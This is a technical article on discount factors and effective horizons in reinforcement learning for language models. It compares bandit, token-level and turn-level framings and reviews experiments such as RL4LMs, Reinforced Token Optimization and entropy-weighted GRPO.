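# Discount factors and effective horizons in reinforcement learning for language models

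## What a discount factor does and what an effective horizon is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. Rewards often come late. A chess program learns whether it won only after the last move, and a language model solving a maths problem gets its reward only after it has written an answer. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a late reward counts towards the actions before it. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. At γ = 0 only the reward that follows immediately counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it comes.

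Developers of language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes two main sources of reward at this point. One is a second network trained on human judgements to predict which answers people prefer, and the other is a program that checks answers in mathematics or code. Both settings differ considerably from the control problems and games for which researchers developed the theory of discounting, and some of the reasons for discounting do not apply to them.

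### The basic terms in one small example

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto's textbook describes in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step, the learner observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up the rewards, such as one game or one trip through a maze. A rollout is one sampled run of the policy through an episode.

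*Lecture 3*, Lambert's course lecture on the mathematics, applies this framework to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) produced so far. The action is the next token, which is appended to the text to form the new state. The episode is one prompt with its completion, and the reward comes at the end. Treating each token as a step is only one way to divide the process, but it is enough for an example.

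Suppose the prompt is "What is 6 × 7?" and the model writes "The answer is 42." in five tokens, the last being the full stop. A checking program then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the five rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The return from a given step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end, so without discounting each token has a return of 1.

The value of a state is the policy's average return from that state. If the model gets this sum right six times in ten, the prompt has a value of 0.6. A critic is a learned model that predicts such values. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus the value of the state. Suppose the model always begins "The answer is" and then writes 42 with probability 0.6. Writing 42 leads to a return of 1, so its advantage is 0.4, while any other number leads to a return of 0 and has an advantage of −0.6.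 The opening words and the full stop after the number have an advantage of zero because they don't change the chance of success, which depends only on the number.

Policy gradient methods turn these numbers into training. For every action in a rollout, the procedure works out which change in the model's parameters θ would make that action more likely, and scales the change by a score Ψ:

Δθ ∝ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

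Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative one less likely. The score can be the total reward of the rollout, the return from step t onwards, or the advantage. All three give the same update on average. Earlier rewards can be left out because the action cannot affect them. Subtracting a value that depends only on the state doesn't change the average update either, because the action probabilities must sum to 1. The three scores differ in how much noise they add to the update. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible, though in practice it has to be estimated.

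The discount factor enters through the score. It changes the return, hence the advantage, hence which tokens training reinforces and how strongly.

### The discounted return and its horizon

With discounting, the return from step t becomes

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. In the arithmetic example the only reward follows the fifth token, so the first token has a return of γ⁴. That is 0.96 at γ = 0.99 and about 0.026 at γ = 0.4. At γ = 0 the token "42" earns nothing, because its own immediate reward is zero, and the full stop collects all the credit.

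Lowering γ can change which behaviour is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between two branches. The right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². This return is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1, and peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. The best policy takes the left branch when γ is very small, because the 50 is discounted to almost nothing. It takes the right branch at intermediate values, where the 50 counts for much more than the loss that follows. When γ is close to 1, it takes the left branch again, because the loss nearly cancels the gain.

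The usual measure of how far ahead a discount factor γ reaches is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). To derive it, suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever. The discounted return satisfies Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, and because every step looks the same, this becomes G = 1 + γG, so G = 1/(1−γ). The endless stream of discounted rewards is therefore worth as much as 1/(1−γ) undiscounted ones. A second measure is the half-life, the delay h at which a reward counts for half its undiscounted value. Solving γʰ = 0.5 gives h = ln 0.5 / ln γ.

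But episodes end. If H steps remain, the sum has only H terms and equals (1−γᴴ)/(1−γ). At γ = 1 this formula gives 0/0, but the sum is H because each term is 1. The last column below applies this limit to an episode of 100 steps.

| γ | Effective horizon 1/(1−γ), in steps | Half-life ln 0.5 / ln γ, in steps | Capped sum for H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 (limit) | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
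| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 19.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 63.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 95.2 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | 100 |

The effective horizon grows much faster as γ approaches 1. Raising γ from 0 to 0.4 adds less than one step, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900, so a difference in the third decimal place may matter more than one in the first. The effect also depends on episode length. Over 100 steps, γ = 0.999 and γ = 1 give nearly the same sum of rewards, and the sums differ noticeably only in episodes of several hundred steps or more. At γ = 1, the discount sets no limit, so the horizon is the end of the episode.

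Under either measure, rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. For γ near 1, a reward 1/(1−γ) steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 100 that is 300 steps away counts for 4.9, more than an immediate reward of 4. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) says that rewards are neglected when they lie far beyond the effective horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a stricter definition, the number of steps needed to include all but a fraction ε of the total weight. For ordinary discounting, this is ln ε / ln γ, rounded up. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, it is 299 steps, about three times the 100 steps given by 1/(1−γ).

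Terminology also varies. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) reserves "effective horizon" for the half-life and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". He remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan farther than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead, which is consistent with both columns of the table. Below, "effective horizon" means 1/(1−γ), cut off at the end of the episode.

### Why discount at all

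The oldest reason for discounting is mathematical. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to infinity, and two policies with infinite totals can't be compared. An endless undiscounted task can go wrong even when the total is finite. Hutter describes an agent that receives nothing until it first takes a certain action, and then receives a single reward of (k−1)/k if it acted at cycle k. The reward is always slightly larger if the agent waits, so with a fixed lifetime it should act in the last cycle. As the lifetime grows without limit, the best time to act gets later and later, and the agent ends up with nothing. A discount factor below 1 solves both problems when rewards are bounded. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it also makes the Bellman operator a contraction, which means that each round of recomputing values from their successors brings any two sets of estimates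 closer together, and the computation converges.

None of this applies when every episode ends after a bounded number of steps. The sum is then finite at any γ, and one can compute values backwards from the last step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the rule that episodes may be infinitely long or γ may be 1, but not both. A completion with a maximum length satisfies this rule even with γ = 1.

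Another reason to discount is uncertainty about when an episode will end. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) proves that maximizing reward over an episode of unknown length is equivalent to weighting each step by the probability that the episode is still running. If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, this is ordinary discounting. For example, a 1% chance gives γ = 0.99 and an average length of 100 steps, which is also the effective horizon. But if training samples whole rollouts, including their actual endings, the average return already reflects the chance of stopping, and a further discount would count it twice. This reason therefore applies only when training episodes run longer, or end more predictably, than the situations the developer has in mind.

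Discounting also reduces noise, which is a problem even in finite episodes. The return from an early action reflects both that action and everything that came after, and its variance grows with the length of the episode. Schulman and colleagues therefore start from an undiscounted problem and introduce γ only as an estimation tool. It gives distant rewards less weight, which lowers the variance but adds bias, since some of those rewards were consequences of the action. The bias stays small if the action's effect on later rewards fades within about 1/(1−γ) steps.

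This trade helped in their experiments with simulated robots. A two-legged walker did best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, an effective horizon of 100 to 200 steps, although episodes could last 2,000. Each step was a hundredth of a second, so the walker learned a fast and stable gait mostly from rewards within the next one or two seconds. But it received a reward at every step, largely for its forward speed, so a stumble quickly lowered its reward. A language model that is scored only at the end gets no such early feedback. In the arithmetic example, the consequence of writing "42" does not fade before the reward arrives, so a steep discount would remove signal along with the noise.

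Scarce data can favour a lower γ for a related reason. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018), building on a 2015 result by Jiang and colleagues, studies agents that plan with a learned, imperfect model of their environment. These agents did best when they planned with a smaller discount factor than the one used to score them, and the best value rose as the learned model became more accurate. *POMRL* (2022) similarly reports that the best planning horizon lengthens with more data or better prior knowledge of the environment. The γ in a configuration file may therefore reflect only how far ahead the estimates were reliable, rather than how much its author cares about the future.

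Finally, a developer may discount to get results sooner. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot receives 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and it shows no improvement. The return is 1 whether the robot escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so it doesn't reward speed. A discount below 1 would, and so would a penalty of 1 for every step spent inside. This reason for discounting still applies in finite episodes, but it is a choice about the task, and a developer can build it into the reward without changing γ. Lambert gives γ = 1 as the typical setting for language models.

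### Three meanings of "horizon"

The effective horizon is a property of a training objective and is measured in steps. One can determine it from a run's settings without examining the trained model. Two other quantities are also called "horizon."

A trained model's planning horizon is how far ahead its behaviour takes consequences into account. The training objective does not determine this horizon, so only tests of the model can establish it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that if each action affected only the immediate reward, an agent could maximize the discounted return at any γ by maximizing each immediate reward. Training on such a task would not reward looking ahead, even at γ = 0.999. A long effective horizon makes foresight pay off only where actions affect later rewards. A language model may also plan ahead because of habits from pretraining, even if reinforcement learning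 never rewarded planning.

People also use "horizon" to mean the length of task a model can complete, a measure of competence that evaluators commonly express as the time a skilled person would need. A model may finish a day's worth of programming by fixing one failing test after another, without planning much beyond the next fix, while a single chess move can require a deep search. Growth in the length of tasks that models complete is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead they weigh consequences, and even weaker evidence of the discount factor used in training.

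*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses the term "effective horizon" differently, for a measure of how hard an environment is to learn. The measure is based on a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions and then judges each by m random rollouts to the end of the episode. The effective horizon is the smallest achievable value of k + log_A m, where A is the number of available actions. This is roughly the number of steps of exhaustive search needed to learn the environment. In the paper's experiments, it predicted the success of standard algorithms better than earlier measures did.

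The effective horizon of Laidlaw and colleagues can be small where 1/(1−γ) has to be large. If an environment gives a reward of 1 for every correct action, and all the rewards are then moved to the end of the episode, γ must be high enough for the objective to reach the last step. Their effective horizon stays as short as before, because random rollouts run to the end and collect the delayed reward without any search. They set γ = 1 throughout their paper, so a short effective horizon in their sense does not imply short-sighted training.

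## Choosing what counts as one step: a response, a token or a turn

A discount factor applies once per step, so the effect of a value such as γ = 0.99 depends on what counts as a step. In the arithmetic example above, each token was a step. A developer can also treat a whole response as one step, or divide a longer interaction into turns, where a turn is one complete model output followed by a reply from a user, a tool or another environment. Below, γ_token is the discount per generated token and γ_turn is the discount per turn.

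### Three ways to divide the same run

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with one action per context, one reward and no later consequences. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learning problem reduces to this form when actions do not affect the next state. It cites earlier machine translation work that treated a full translated sentence as a single action. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences supplies the reward, usually has the same form. Lambert points out that the prompts come from a dataset, so a response does not affect the next prompt.

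The token-level MDP splits that response into its tokens, as in the arithmetic example, and the transitions between tokens are deterministic. In *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the episode ends when the model writes an end-of-sequence token or uses up its token budget. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) presents both the bandit view and the token view of the same RLHF problem. The prompt, text and final reward are the same in both views, which differ only in whether the whole response or each token counts as one step.

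A turn-level MDP can cover several turns. In *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains language models by having them play games against themselves, the state is the complete context, such as the game position or the conversation so far, and the action is a complete response. The transition can be random because an opponent, user or tool may reply in different ways. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SeeUPO* that this formulation becomes the contextual bandit again if the interaction has only one turn.

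| | Contextual bandit | Token-level MDP | Turn-level MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt | The prompt and the tokens so far | The history so far and the state of the environment |
| Action | The whole response | The next token | The whole response |
| Transition | None | The token joins the text | The response and the reply to it join the history |
| Reward | One score for the response | Usually zero until the last token, which receives the score | A score after each turn, or one score at the end |
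| End of episode | After the response | The end-of-sequence token or the token limit | The end of the conversation, game or task, or a turn limit |

The unit of a step and the length of an episode are separate choices. A token-level MDP can span several turns. Its state then grows by one token at a time within a response and by a whole block of text when the environment replies. *Turn-PPO* (2025) identifies these jumps as a source of noise in training the critic. A developer can also nest token-level steps within turn-level steps, as *When Greedy Wins* (2025) does, and give each level its own discount.

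*Stratagem* (2026), another method that trains models through games, argues for turns because a single reward at the end of a game is hard to attribute across thousands of tokens, and a meaningful unit of reasoning spans many tokens. A ten-turn game has only ten decisions to credit, although all the tokens within a turn share the same credit. *Stratagem* also cites the computation needed for gradients through entire sequences, but this reason is less convincing because the gradient for a whole response is itself a sum over its tokens.

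### When a response and its tokens give the same update

That sum is also the reason why the bandit and the token-level MDP can lead to identical training. A language model writes a response y to a prompt x one token at a time, so the probability of the response is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If the response earns a reward R, the policy gradient update in the bandit view is therefore

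R ∇ log π(y | x) = Σₜ R ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In the token view, each token's gradient is multiplied by the return from that token onwards. With a single reward R at the end, token t of T has return γ_token^(T−t) R. At γ_token = 1 this is R for every token, and the two updates match term by term for every rollout, not just on average. They still match if training subtracts the same baseline from R in both.

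Suppose the model answers "The answer is 42." and the prompt has a value of 0.6, as before. Under the bandit view, the response scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and all five tokens receive that score, including the full stop, whose true advantage is zero. This error averages out over many samples. If the model sometimes ends with an exclamation mark instead, that token also gets 0.4 whenever it follows a right answer, and the two effects cancel because the probabilities must sum to 1. In a small batch they don't cancel exactly, which adds noise to the update.

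In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) treated the whole response as a single action because the preference model rewards only complete responses. They trained with REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient method, and compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual method in RLHF at the time. PPO takes several training steps on each batch of rollouts, limits how far each step can move the policy, and normally uses a critic to score every token. REINFORCE had a win rate 3.2% to 20.3% higher, depending on the dataset and model. This suggests that a token-level critic is not essential when the only learned reward comes at the end, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of treating the response as one step, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

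However, this equivalence fails when γ_token is below 1, because early tokens then receive less credit than late ones, while the bandit view has nothing to discount. The discount matters even for methods without a critic, such as group-relative methods, which sample several responses to each prompt and score each response against the group's average. Hu and colleagues prove that plain policy gradient updates with these scores are unbiased without a discount, but that this guarantee fails with one.

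With a critic, the match no longer holds for individual rollouts, because the critic gives each token its own score. Exact predictions reduce the noise in the update without changing its average, but wrong predictions change the average if training uses them in place of observed rewards.

Token-level rewards have a similar effect. If they add up to the reward for the response and γ_token = 1, the average update is unchanged, even though each token's return leaves out earlier rewards. If they add up to something else, the training objective is different. A common case is the KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. PPO usually applies it token by token, while Ahmadian and colleagues subtract the total from the response's score. Both versions have the same objective when γ_token = 1.

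Even with γ = 1, two implementation details can also make training differ between the views. First, many programs average the training loss over the tokens of each response, although the derivation above does not. In Lambert's example, each token then has a weight of 0.25 in a four-token response and 0.14 in a seven-token response. Second, a group-relative score compares every token with the value of the prompt rather than the value of the text so far. The resulting error averages out in a plain policy gradient, but Hu and colleagues show that it may not when PPO's clipping rule, which limits policy changes, cuts off some of the updates. The error doesn't arise in the bandit view because the prompt is the only state.

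### What the token view adds

If the two views can give the same update, the token view is useful only when it adds information about which tokens mattered. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from an inconsistency in ordinary RLHF, where the preference model evaluates whole responses, as in a bandit, but PPO optimizes token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids this inconsistency because its original derivation treats each whole response as one action. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

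Rafailov and colleagues derive the same method again in the token-level MDP. Write π_ref for the model before this training, β for the strength of the KL penalty, and V* for the best achievable value of a state, with the penalty included. For the optimal policy π*, each token a in state s that leads to state s′ satisfies

β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the token's own reward plus the change in value it causes. This is a form of advantage, so how much training has raised or lowered a token's probability can serve as an estimate of how much that token helped. Summing over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for any two responses to it, so it drops out when they are compared. Preferences between whole responses are therefore enough to fit scores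 for individual tokens.

The derivation works without a discount (γ = 1), although earlier results of this kind needed γ below 1. A growing text can never return to a previous state, so the derivation can work backward from the end of a finite episode.

To see whether real models assign credit in this way, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They then inserted two errors, a salary of 250,000 dollars and a management position, into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors. Only a few examples support this finding, and the researchers call for larger studies. They also used the trained model's probabilities to search for better summaries, keeping five candidate texts at each step instead of one. This raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more than five led to very long summaries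 and lower win rates, so the scores are not reliable enough for unlimited search.

In *DPO Meets PPO*, Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) use these token scores as rewards. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization, first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with a reward for each token proportional to the log-ratio above. The last token also receives a small reward model's score for the whole response. Zhong and colleagues suggest a low weight on the token rewards to keep them from dominating.

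They support the method with an argument about search. If there are A possible tokens and responses have H tokens, a learner that receives only whole-response scores may have to try all A^H responses to find the best one. If the token rewards are instead a strong model's log-probabilities, the learner can discard every continuation of a beginning that is already too improbable, because the probability of a text can only fall as it grows. When some response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ), this search needs at most A^min(ξ+1, H) trials. With two possible tokens, three-token responses and ξ = 1, that is 4 trials instead of 8. The gap is enormous for realistic vocabularies, but it exaggerates the practical benefit. Training starts from a pretrained model, which, as Ahmadian and colleagues stress, already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens. The calculation also assumes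 that informative token rewards are already available.

The experiments are more directly relevant to the choice of step. Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, an open model, and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, corrected for length. Reinforced Token Optimization scored 27.0 and ordinary PPO 19.5. It also matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data. They also compared versions that used the same token rewards but delivered them at different points. The score was 27.0 with rewards on every token, 23.8 with each sentence's rewards moved to its end, and 21.1 with all rewards moved to the last token. All three versions gave any given response the same total reward, so at γ_token = 1 they had the same objective. The difference must come from how easily credit could be assigned to individual tokens during training.

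This reconciles the result with that of Ahmadian and colleagues. Splitting a response into tokens helps little when the only signal is one final score, but it can help a lot when a second source of information, such as DPO, spreads the credit among the tokens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a method that uses a different source. It divides a response's score among its tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model drew on each token.

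*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) proposes treating short segments of text as steps. Segments carry more complete meaning than single tokens and allow finer credit assignment than sentences. When the segment-level reward model supplied only one combined reward per response, performance was slightly below that of the ordinary bandit design. This again suggests that the benefit depends on giving rewards at the finer level during training.

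### What the response view leaves out

None of these refinements extends training beyond the end of the response. The bandit framing gives the first token of a response as much credit for the final score as the last one, which is equivalent to γ_token = 1. But it gives no weight to what the user does next or what the model then has to do in reply, which is equivalent to γ_turn = 0.

Suppose a user asks for a script to remove duplicate customers from a file. The model can guess what counts as a duplicate and write the script at once, or it can ask whether two records with the same email address but different names are duplicates. A reward model scores each of the next three turns as follows.

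| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total at γ_turn = 0 | Total at γ_turn = 0.7 | Total at γ_turn = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| Ask first | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.09 | 1.59 |

In the first turn, asking a clarifying question scores 0.3 less than guessing because the question looks unhelpful. In the second turn, the model writes a first version using the user's answer if it asked, or repairs its guess if it guessed, and the scores are equal. By the third turn, asking scores 0.5 more because the clarified script does what the user wanted. Asking has the higher discounted return when 0.5 γ_turn² exceeds 0.3, which requires γ_turn above about 0.77.

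Bandit training reinforces the guess. Giving better credit to the tokens inside the question or switching to the token-level MDP would not help as long as the episode still ends with the response. Many RLHF prompts contain earlier turns of a conversation, so a model trained this way can learn to take them into account, but it gets no training signal from what happens after its response.

Rafailov and colleagues likewise blame the single-turn bandit formulation for making it hard to train models to converse interactively. They propose extending DPO to branching conversations and say that PPO is not applicable to this setting, but the later papers *Turn-PPO* and *When Greedy Wins* both apply PPO across turns.

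In bandit training, later consequences can enter only through the reward itself. A person comparing the two responses may prefer the question because they foresee that it will lead to a better script, and a reward model trained on such judgements could then score the question above the guess. The model learns what the raters expect to work, and nothing that happens in the real third turn can correct their mistakes. How far ahead a run trained the model to look therefore depends on what the people or programs assigning the rewards took into account, as well as on the run's settings.

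A method can also treat each turn as a bandit problem and still account for later turns. *SeeUPO* (Hu et al.) credits each turn with its contribution to the return of the whole interaction. It updates the last turn first and works backwards, so each earlier turn trains against later turns that have already improved. On two benchmarks for agents that use tools, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way solved an average of 60.8% of tasks, a relative improvement of 43% to 55% over other algorithms. Those algorithms trained on the same multi-turn tasks, so the gain is evidence about the update method rather than the benefit of a longer horizon.

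### Converting discounts between tokens and turns

Once an episode covers several turns, a developer has to decide whether the discount applies per token or per turn. The same number has very different effects in the two cases. If every turn has L tokens, then

γ_turn = γ_token^L and γ_token = γ_turn^(1/L)

If each turn is 500 tokens long, a token-level discount of 0.99 compounds to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, per turn, so a reward one turn later loses more than 99% of its weight. The effective horizon is 100 tokens, a fifth of a turn. A turn-level discount of 0.95 corresponds to about 0.9999 per token and has an effective horizon of 20 turns, or roughly 10,000 tokens. In the customer file example, asking the question has the higher discounted return only if γ_token is above about 0.9995. At 0.99, the advantage of 0.5 two turns later is worth about 0.00002 in the first turn.

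The conversion depends heavily on the length of the turn:

| Tokens per turn | γ_turn if γ_token = 0.99 | γ_turn if γ_token = 0.999 | γ_turn if γ_token = 0.9999 | γ_token if γ_turn = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.99897 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.606 | 0.951 | 0.99990 |
| 5,000 | almost 0 | 0.0067 | 0.607 | 0.99999 |
| 50,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.0067 | 0.999999 |

A per-token discount factor that preserves much of a reward's weight over many turns when turns are short may preserve almost none over a single turn when the model reasons at length before it acts. At γ_token = 0.9999, a reward that comes after one more turn keeps 95% of its weight if that turn has 500 tokens, but less than 1% if it has 50,000.

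Turns also vary in length within a single run, so no single γ_turn matches a given γ_token. A token-level discount puts pressure on the model to be brief, because each extra token of reasoning reduces the present value of later rewards. A turn-level discount does not, because a turn counts as one step however long it is. The delay before a reward also depends on whether text from tools and users counts as steps. *When Greedy Wins* computes token-level advantages only for the tokens that the model generates. If an implementation instead counts every token in the context as a step, a long file returned by a tool causes later rewards to be discounted more, even though the model made no decisions in the meantime.

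Neither unit measures clock time. The simulated walker's steps all lasted equally long, so an effective horizon in steps could be converted directly to seconds, but a language model's turns vary in duration. One tool call may return within a second, while another may start a computation that runs overnight or send an email that is answered the next day. With γ_turn = 0.95, an effective horizon of 20 turns could cover less than a minute of quick file searches or almost three weeks of daily correspondence.

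## Setting the discount within a single response

When an episode consists of one prompt and one response, γ_token is the only discount to set, and developers almost always set it to 1. Lambert traces this convention to the bandit view, because γ_token = 1 makes a token-by-token algorithm treat all the tokens as parts of the same action.

The argument that discounting reduces noise held for the simulated walker, but it is weak here because multiplying a single final reward by 0.5 halves both the signal and the noise. On-policy distillation can use γ_token = 0, but only because it compares every token with a teacher model's predictions, so each token receives its reward immediately.

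### An early experiment that favoured discounting

The convention was less settled in 2022. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022) released RL4LMs, an open library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and recommended a token-level discount below 1. They observed that most of the recent work, including Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper, used the bandit setting, which RL4LMs could reproduce with γ = 1.

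Ramamurthy and colleagues ran their test on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. It read up to 64 tokens of an IMDB film review and wrote the next 48. A classifier rewarded positive sentiment, and a token-level KL penalty discouraged drift from the original model. They also measured perplexity, which is low when the text is probable under an ordinary language model. This makes it a rough measure of naturalness. They trained with PPO and with NLPO, their own variant of PPO that excludes improbable tokens during training.

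| γ_token | PPO: sentiment | PPO: perplexity | NLPO: sentiment | NLPO: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.489 | 32.4 | 0.489 | 32.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 | 0.490 | 37.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 | 0.637 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 | 0.624 | 43.7 |

At γ = 0.5, with an effective horizon of two tokens, the models learned almost nothing. Between γ = 0.95 and γ = 1, sentiment scores differed by less than the variation between runs, but perplexity was 7.5 points higher at γ = 1 with PPO and 11 points higher with NLPO. PPO with no KL penalty reached a perplexity of 41.9 and a sentiment score of 0.838. The undiscounted runs thus lost about as much naturalness as the unpenalized run, but their sentiment scores improved much less.

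Every continuation had exactly 48 tokens, so the discount cannot have worked by shortening the text, but it did change the balance between the two parts of the reward. At γ = 0.95, the final sentiment score has a weight of 0.95⁴⁷, or 9%, in the first token's return. The KL penalties, which apply at every token, keep 38% of their total weight. For the first token, the penalty is therefore about four times as strong relative to the score as it is at γ = 1. This may explain part of the gain in naturalness, and if so, a stronger KL penalty without a discount might have done as well. The runs also used λ = 0.95 in the advantage estimator, which can make credit fade with distance even without a discount. The paper describes 0.95 as its standard discount but lists 0.99 among the settings for this task, a discrepancy that matters for replication.

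The result suggests that γ = 1 can destabilize training, but it comes from one small model, very short texts and a reward that was easy to exploit. Later practice favored γ = 1.

### How the final reward reaches each token

Suppose a response has T tokens and earns a reward R with the last one. The discounted return from the first token is γ^(T−1) R. This is a single number for the whole response, so the exact gradient of its average gives every token the same weight:

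∇J = E[ Σₜ γ^(T−1) R ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

For any token t, the weight splits into two factors, γ^(T−1) = γ^(t−1) · γ^(T−t). The second factor discounts a reward that comes T−t steps after the token. The first discounts the token's own position, t−1 steps after the start. Most implementations compute the discounted return from each token and leave out the first factor, so they weight token t by γ^(T−t), which favours late tokens.

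At γ = 0.95, a token 50 steps before the end has a weight of 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. At γ = 0.999, a token 1,000 steps before the end has a weight of about 0.37. In a 1,001-token response at γ = 0.999, the exact gradient weights every token by about 0.37, while common practice weights the first token by about 0.37, the middle one by about 0.61 and the last one by 1.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested how omitting the factor affects performance. They trained simulated robots using PPO with and without it, in 12 combinations of task and discount, and measured the discounted return, which the exact gradient should maximize. PPO without the factor still did better in 8 of the 12.

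Zhang and colleagues argue that the exact update can do worse because it makes little use of late steps. At γ = 0.95 the factor falls below 0.05 after 59 steps, but an episode can last 1,000. The later steps resemble the early ones, and training on them improves the network's internal features. To test this, the researchers flipped the sign of the reward from the point where the factor drops below 0.05, so that training on late steps reinforced the wrong behaviour. The exact update then won by a wide margin in 10 of 12 cases. They also built a version that used late steps only to train the features. It improved on the exact update in all eight cases where that update had lost, and roughly matched common practice in five of them.

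In one respect, omitting the factor matters less for language models. Each state contains all the text so far, so it can occur at only one position, and the missing factor is a fixed positive weight on that state. If training could adjust each state's probabilities independently, this weight would change the speed of learning but not the best policy. But a real network shares its parameters across all states, and where their updates conflict, omitting the factor favours the later tokens.

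Zhang and colleagues also studied the case where developers care about the undiscounted return but train the critic with a discount below 1. They tested five discounts from 0.95 to 1, and the best was always below 1, partly because a lower discount reduced noise and partly because the critic generalized worse at γ = 1. Averaging the critic's training targets over extra sampled next states should help, or at least not hurt. This roughly held at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 the averaging clearly lowered performance in four of six tasks. These critics were trained from scratch, whereas a language model's critic often starts from the pretrained model, as it did in RL4LMs. Methods without a critic don't have this problem.

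### Giving later tokens less weight

A recent proposal shifts credit in the opposite direction. Chawla, Salvi and Baidya (2026), in *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO*, start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the best-known of the group-relative methods, which also divides each response's score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They then multiply the update for token t by

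wₜ = γ₁ · γ₂ · … · γₜ, where γₛ = exp(−α Hₛ)

Here Hₛ is the model's uncertainty at token s, measured as the entropy of its next-token probabilities divided by the largest possible entropy, and α sets the strength of the discount. The weight starts near 1 and can only fall, and it falls fastest where the model is most uncertain. For example, with the paper's α of 0.5, an average entropy of 0.3 nats and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, the weight would be about 0.08 after 200 tokens.

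Chawla and colleagues call this a discount, but it resembles the factor γ^(t−1) that common practice drops, with a different γ at each token. It does not reduce the value of a late reward. They argue that a token sampled from many plausible options gives a noisy update. But the product also reduces the weight of confident tokens that follow an uncertain passage, which the argument about noise does not justify. A second version applies the weights only to responses with below-average rewards, so that successful responses keep full credit at every token.

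The evidence for an improvement is weak. The models were trained on 800 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tested on 500. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 84.6% for plain GRPO, 84.8% with the weights on all responses and 84.6% with the selective weights, each with a margin of error of 3.2 points. The untrained model had also scored 84.6% before Chawla and colleagues subtracted 1.5 points to allow for sensitivity to the prompt format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the selective version scored 68.6% and plain GRPO 66.0%, a difference that is also within the margins of error.

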